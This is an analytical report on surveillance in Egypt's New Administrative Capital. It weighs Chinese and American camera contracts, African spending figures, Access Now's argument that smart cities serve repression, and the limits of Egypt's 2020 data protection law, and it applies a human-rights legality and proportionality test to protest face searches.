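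Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that researchers put total spending on smart-city surveillance technology at $2 billion or more. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, together about 57 percent of the total. According to a footnote, there were no figures for two of the 11 countries studied, and the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete.

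The $2 billion total is therefore a reasonable minimum for the group, but the release does not give Egypt's share. The total may also include spending on non-Chinese technology. The introduction to CIVICUS's interview with Wakabi, *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, describes the total as spending on "Chinese-built surveillance infrastructure", but the footnote describes it as spending on face recognition and car tracking and does not mention the suppliers' nationality. If the footnote is more accurate, the total could include Honeywell's contract.

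The ranking is also hard to reconcile with an earlier figure from the Institute of Development Studies, which said in 2023 that Zambia had spent more than $250 million on Chinese safe-city systems. That would put Zambia ahead of Kenya. The 2026 report may have used a narrower definition, since a safe-city package also includes items such as control rooms and radios.

Chinese companies supplied equipment and technology to all 11 countries, including Egypt, according to Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei*. This finding is at the country level and is not evidence that any particular Egyptian city has Chinese cameras. In its 2023 statement, IDS had used Egypt as the example of a country that adopted an American safe-city package, from Honeywell.

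The researchers also found "no compelling evidence" that the systems reduce crime or terrorism, and that governments often use them to watch opponents and journalists. They recommend specific laws on public surveillance, court approval for some kinds of monitoring, and contracts that limit data transfers abroad.

### Does China export a surveillance model?

Critics of Huawei often claim that China exports its way of governing along with its equipment. *US-China AI Rivalry Escalates in Egypt* attributes this fear to Washington. The European Center for Populism Studies (2025) calls China a "central enabler" of Egypt's digital authoritarianism through infrastructure and governance models.

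The way China sells its technology gives some support for this. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* reports that Chinese state banks often finance smart-city projects on condition that buyers use Chinese suppliers. A government that needs credit may accept a complete package without comparing its parts. The iFlytek presentation is the best Egyptian example of a model on offer, because it proposed a way of policing that joined cameras to a population database, and illustrated its video products with the insignia of the Chinese police ministry.

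ACUD ordered its camera network from Honeywell in 2018, more than seven years before Huawei's bid became public, so Egypt's interest in thousands of cameras and a central control room did not depend on a Chinese supplier. The European Center for Populism Studies also names Western companies, including Sandvine, NSO Group, FinFisher and Nokia Networks, in its account of how Egypt acquired its digital controls. An IDS review, *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, found "little direct evidence" that Chinese surveillance products have more authoritarian potential than those from elsewhere.

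African governments choose Chinese systems because they are available and affordable and seem to address local security problems, according to DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023). DFRLab also warns against romanticising this choice when a government has few alternatives. Egypt has more alternatives than most. The Belfer Center (2026) describes its foreign policy as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment", and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that neither Cairo nor Beijing wants an exclusive relationship.

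Egypt's 2024 package of agreements with Huawei included training, chip-design research and an Arabic language model, which a government might ask for if it wanted local industry as well as imported equipment. In September 2026, Egypt welcomed Xi and announced an Nvidia-based data centre within nine days. Because Egypt can play suppliers against each other in this way, it is unlikely to passively adopt anyone else's model.

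The text of the August tender would be better evidence than any of this, because it would show who proposed identifying people from a population database. If the government requested that feature, the demand was Egyptian and an American company might have met it too. If Huawei and iFlytek added it themselves, the case that China exports a surveillance model would be stronger. Bloomberg obtained the companies' offer, but the accounts of its report do not describe what the government requested.

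Egypt also risks becoming dependent on a supplier, even if it designs the system itself. Cybersecurity consultant Mohamed Magdy told Alhurra that keeping servers in Egypt does not guarantee control over the software, encryption keys and updates. Azzam added that switching suppliers later could require rebuilding some systems at great cost, and that the same could happen with a Western provider.

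## The case that this is a surveillance city, and the replies

The digital-rights group Access Now argues that smart cities under authoritarian governments are really surveillance cities. It makes the case in Access Now's *Dictators in Egypt and Saudi Arabia love smart cities projects*, which also covers NEOM, a planned city in north-west Saudi Arabia. For Egypt, the argument has four premises:

1. The city collects data on everyone in public.
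2. The state can reach that data.
3. The state punishes peaceful dissent.
4. No law or court effectively restrains it.

Access Now concludes that the systems threaten assembly, speech and privacy even if nobody openly misuses them, because people who expect the state to identify them will censor themselves. Nobody has publicly traced an arrest to the new capital's cameras, so the argument concerns what the state could do and how people react to that possibility.

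### What the city records

Access Now describes a plan for a "smart column" every 250 metres, with sensors, public Wi-Fi, cameras and lighting. The political scientist Šárka Waisová (2022), in *The Tragedy of Smart Cities in Egypt*, mentions mobile phone trackers and digital checkpoints at public transport stations. The journalist and activist Hossam el-Hamalawy, in *Cairo’s Panopticon 2.0*, cites urban planners who saw the designs and expect gates that track every car and person entering or leaving.

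El-Hamalawy also reports that Major General Ahmad Zaki Abdin, who used to run the project, spoke of more than 28,000 cameras, far more than Honeywell's 6,000. Abdin may have been describing the finished city, since Honeywell's figure was for phase one and the same density across the planned 700 square kilometres would take 25,000 cameras.

However, filming people does not identify them, and Access Now cites no facial recognition system in the new capital. This objection is weaker for civil servants who commute. According to Waisová, their employers give them electronic tickets that work only between their home station and their workplace, so the ticketing system can record their journeys without cameras.

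### Who can see the footage

The armed forces own most of ACUD, the company that owns the data. Waisová writes that ACUD is under no civilian control, although a housing ministry agency owns the rest of it.

In April 2015, the Egyptian government created a committee to link CCTV in every province into a national grid. An assistant interior minister chairs it, and its members include military intelligence, general intelligence and the domestic security agency, according to el-Hamalawy. Abdin said the Interior Ministry would run the control centre for the new capital's cameras. If so, the police would already have the footage and would not need to request it from ACUD.

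The ministry also runs the security operations centre that analyses video from across Egypt. *Inside the Surveillance Apparatus* (el-Hamalawy and M_Osint, 2026) estimates from shots of the control room in a promotional film that 76 officers work there on each shift. The film credits facial recognition with helping to solve a criminal case, which el-Hamalawy and M_Osint call the ministry's first official acknowledgement that it uses the technology. They think the centre probably runs on Huawei infrastructure, as a national emergency network that Sisi opened in 2022 reportedly does, but the ministry has not named its supplier.

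A 2018 cybercrime law requires telecoms companies and internet providers to store data on users' online activity for 180 days and give it to the authorities on request, according to Access Now's *Egypt’s new data protection law* (2020). Those who refuse can be imprisoned for up to three months. The law would presumably apply to whoever operates the lamppost Wi-Fi.

All of this is evidence of powers and plans, but nobody has shown that a live feed runs from the new capital's streets to a security agency. Abdin's description may also not match the centre Honeywell built. Still, it would be surprising if the security services had no access to street cameras in the city that houses the government and the army's command centre.

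### Arrests and prosecutions

Human Rights Watch has documented the punishment of peaceful dissent in Egypt for years. Its *Protests Still Scare Egypt’s Government* (2020) cites an Egyptian rights group's count of 944 arrests in 21 governorates, including those of at least 72 children, after protests that September. In a submission covering the years since 2019, it reported that police and National Security agents held critics in secret and frequently tortured them.

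Peaceful protest remained "effectively banned" in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Egypt* (2026). The head of the Journalists' Syndicate counted 23 journalists in jail that May. In October a court sentenced the economist Abdel Khaleq Farouk to five years in prison for criticising the government's economic policies. The same month, the authorities sent 168 defendants, including several peaceful activists, to a mass trial on terrorism charges.

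The authorities have eased some of the pressure on critics. In March 2024 they announced the end of a 13-year case over foreign funding of rights groups, and in September 2025 Sisi pardoned the activist Alaa Abdel Fattah, who had been detained almost continuously since 2014. But some defendants in the funding case still face asset freezes, and seven weeks after the pardon, officials at Cairo airport stopped Abdel Fattah from leaving the country.

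A stronger objection is that this evidence concerns the government's conduct, not the camera system. Human Rights Watch does not mention the new capital's cameras in its 2026 report, nor does it appear to have published anything else about them. The closest it comes is a general complaint about "lavish, opaque infrastructure projects" in its *HRW Submission to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2025).

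The best-documented cases also involved other methods. The Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights found that in September and October 2019 police stopped people on the streets of central Cairo, searched their phones and arrested dozens over content that suggested a political leaning. Several of the 2025 prosecutions began with Facebook posts or online videos. In 2023 someone used the spyware Predator against Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who had announced a run for president. ARTICLE 19's *Egypt*, a joint statement by 12 organisations, cites this as part of the government's long history of digital surveillance.

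Cameras would give the police a way to find people after a protest. A phone search works only on someone an officer has stopped, but recorded video can show everyone who attended, including those who left before the police came.

In January 2026 el-Hamalawy and M_Osint wrote that there was no conclusive public evidence of Egypt using facial recognition directly for political repression. This carries some weight because both are critical of the ministry's surveillance. Other sources make contrary claims about other places. In Elitsha News' *Egypt is using the Africa Cup of Nations as an opportunity* (2019), a former member of the football supporters' group Ultras Ahlawy said an identification system had let security officers exclude hundreds of ultras and politically conscious young people from matches. Open Rights Group's *Biometric surveillance* (2023), a set of slides, links drones with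 facial recognition to arrests of fans and activists in 2019, but gives no source.

The lack of a known arrest in the new capital is only weak evidence of restraint, because the city has few residents and the police have little reason to reveal how they find people.

### The data protection law

On paper, Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law is fairly strict. It counts a person's image as personal data, as the English translation in Andersen's *Law No. 151 of 2020* (2026) shows. An organisation that collects such data needs a specific, declared purpose and either consent or another legal basis. It must keep the data secure, delete it when the purpose ends and report any breach to the regulator within 72 hours. Biometric data and data that reveals political opinions are "sensitive", so handling either requires a licence and, unless another law allows it, written consent.

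Article 3 of the law's opening provisions exempts personal data held by "national security authorities" from all of these duties, along with any other data those authorities decide to exclude. The law defines them as the presidency, the defence and interior ministries, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority. They can also have the regulator instruct a company to amend, erase or withhold personal data.

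ACUD is not one of the five exempt bodies, despite its military shareholder. The law should therefore cover footage on ACUD's servers, but not a copy held by the Interior Ministry. If the ministry runs the control centre, as Abdin said it would, the footage may be exempt as soon as it arrives. A security agency could also declare ACUD's copy exempt.

The law required the communications minister to issue executive regulations within six months after it took effect, but they did not appear until November 2025. They contain the law's most specific rules on cameras. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *From Policy to Practice*, anyone who films public places needs a licence or permit, must display a notice, and may use facial recognition only with consent or where a law explicitly authorises it. ACUD could hardly collect consent from everyone on a street, so it would need explicit legal authority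 to use facial recognition on passers-by.

The Personal Data Protection Centre is responsible for enforcement, and its board must include representatives of the defence and interior ministries and the intelligence services. Access Now objected in 2020 that such a regulator could not be independent. In September 2026, theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* described the centre as still not operational, although it had published guidelines for licence applicants by late October.

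The law gives the centre 90 days to decide on an application, but the regulations give it 90 working days, or about 18 weeks. Under both, an application counts as refused if the centre doesn't reply in time. Masaar's *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026) points out that an organisation could therefore fail to comply because the regulator was slow.

The grace period ended on 1 November 2026. The centre had said it would then expect "substantive and good faith compliance", according to Mondaq. It is not known whether ACUD has applied for a camera licence, and one month is too short to judge how the centre will enforce the law.

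*Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law*, a report in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, argues that the regulations have turned a set of principles into a "functioning supervisory regime". This is the best objection to the claim that no law restrains surveillance. It may prove right about property developers, mobile operators and perhaps ACUD, but the police remain outside the regime.

The courts are unlikely to fill that gap. Tony Roberts of the Institute of Development Studies told Context that surveillance goes unchecked in Egypt because the government largely controls the courts and the media. The article contrasts Egypt with Kenya, where the high court ordered stronger rules for a digital identity scheme in 2020 and barred it from collecting DNA and location data.

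Egypt's new criminal procedure code may weaken judicial control further. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories objected that the draft allowed 30-day surveillance orders with no limit on renewals and gave prosecutors some powers that should belong to judges. Human Rights Watch reports that parliament reconsidered only eight articles before Sisi signed the code in November 2025. However, the disputed provisions cover communications and devices, and would not regulate searches of street-camera footage.

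Waisová also claims that everyone who lives in, works in or visits the city is under military jurisdiction, because the state classes properties there as "public and vital facilities". But the rule Waisová cites covers only crimes against such facilities, which it sends to military courts. It could still affect a protester whom the police accuse of damaging a ministry.

### Searching for people at a protest

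International human-rights law permits some surveillance. Egypt has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. Under the usual test, as set out by ARTICLE 19, a clear law must allow the interference, which must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The authorities should also tell people about the surveillance once it has ended, so they can challenge it.

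Suppose 200 people protest outside a ministry without a permit, all peacefully except for one who breaks a window. The police ask the command centre to identify everyone who was there, and in this example the cameras make that possible.

The face search would probably fail the test of legality, which requires a law setting out who may order a search, for which offences and within what limits. Article 3 exempts the Interior Ministry from its duties under the data protection law, but does not give it a defined power to search faces. The search has no clear legal basis unless another law grants that power.

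The police have a legitimate reason to find whoever broke the window. To do that, they need a few minutes of video from the nearest cameras and perhaps a witness, but they don't need the names of the other 199 people. If their real aim is to punish people for attending, the search is unjustified for another reason, because the covenant also protects peaceful assembly.

Proportionality requires weighing the harm against the benefit. To find one suspect, the police would create a list of 199 other people and their likely political opinions, which Egyptian law treats as sensitive data. The list might include a civil servant who was only walking to lunch. Given Egypt's record of prosecutions, being on the list could lead to prison.

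A narrower search could pass the test, for example if a judge approved the use of ten minutes of footage from two cameras to find one person, and required the police to delete the rest and tell the suspect what they had done. The test could therefore permit street cameras and some uses of facial recognition, but only with limits that Egypt has not shown to be in place.

### The replies from officials and residents

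The officials' aims of detecting crime, managing traffic and making the streets safer are legitimate. Automated traffic enforcement could also leave less room for favouritism than an officer at the roadside, an advantage critics seldom mention. The claim that these systems reduce crime is harder to support, because the Institute of Development Studies found no compelling evidence of this in the countries it studied, and there appear to be no published crime figures for the new capital.

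Officials have also promised that Egyptian law and international standards will protect the data, as Arab News reported in September 2021. The promise was premature, because the data protection law had no executive regulations for another four years. It has a firmer basis now, except for data held by the security agencies, which worry critics most. A government spokesman did not respond when Context asked about those concerns.

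Some residents welcome the cameras. Ahmed Ibrahim, a software engineer who bought a flat in the city, told Context that the systems would make life easier and added, "I trust the government." Heba Ahmed, who was planning to move there with her family, said such systems are used in many places but are worrying in a country with Egypt's problems of repression. Two interviews cannot show what most residents think. Buyers also chose the city, whereas many civil servants who commute there had to follow their ministries.

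Ahmed's worry is close to Access Now's claim about self-censorship. Access Now cites no study of behaviour in Egypt, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect does not depend on what the cameras can do, because a civil servant who believes the cameras recognise faces may avoid a protest even if they do not. Official silence about the system makes that belief harder to correct. However, the government already effectively bans protests, so the cameras may add little to the existing fear of arrest.

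Access Now also warns about hackers, who would be a risk even if officials never misused the data. Storing a lot of personal data in one place makes it a more valuable target, and victims cannot change their biometric data after a theft.

Roberts criticises the supplier, Honeywell. He told Context that providing mass surveillance technology to the Egyptian government is "impossible to defend morally" because the state jails and tortures journalists and opposition figures and uses surveillance information against them. On this view, Honeywell is responsible for foreseeable misuse, even without evidence that anyone has misused this particular system.

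Honeywell could reply that its equipment has ordinary public-safety uses, and that Egypt would otherwise have bought similar equipment from another company. The second point is probably true, given how many companies sell such systems, but it does not answer a moral objection to taking part. A contract that restricted facial recognition or access by security agencies would be a better defence, but Honeywell has not published one.

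### Distance and price

Other critics argue that the city's location and cost protect the government from its citizens. Mandour (2021), a political analyst, describes the relocation in *The Sinister Side of Sisi's Urban Development* as an attempt to move the centre of power out of Cairo, where crowds can occupy squares and narrow streets are hard to police. A two-bedroom flat in the new capital cost about $62,000 when Egypt's output per person was around $3,000 a year. Mandour expects such prices to leave the government surrounded by wealthier Egyptians who are less likely to revolt.

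The prices are good evidence that most Egyptians cannot afford to live in the new capital, but weaker evidence of the government's motive. ACUD earns money by selling land, which is reason enough to build for wealthy buyers, and Cairo's congestion is a reason to build a new city. The government may have wanted both the revenue and the protection.

Waisová describes how permits, as well as prices, keep people out of the city. Buyers needed ACUD's permission, and more than 50,000 civil servants went through security checks before their transfer. Waisová argues that this favours people loyal to Sisi and is especially hard on single women, who by local custom can rarely move without their parents and so have to commute. The study, published in 2022 before most of the ministries moved, relies on documents, news reports and several interviews. It gives no figures for how many people the authorities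 turned away.

Prices, permits and distance would keep people out even if the city had no cameras. They also complicate Access Now's argument, because a city that excludes poorer and less loyal Egyptians has fewer potential protesters to film. Most of the people on camera would be civil servants whom the state has already vetted. For them, the greater risk may be a record of everyday contacts, such as a lunch with a journalist or a meeting of colleagues planning a strike.
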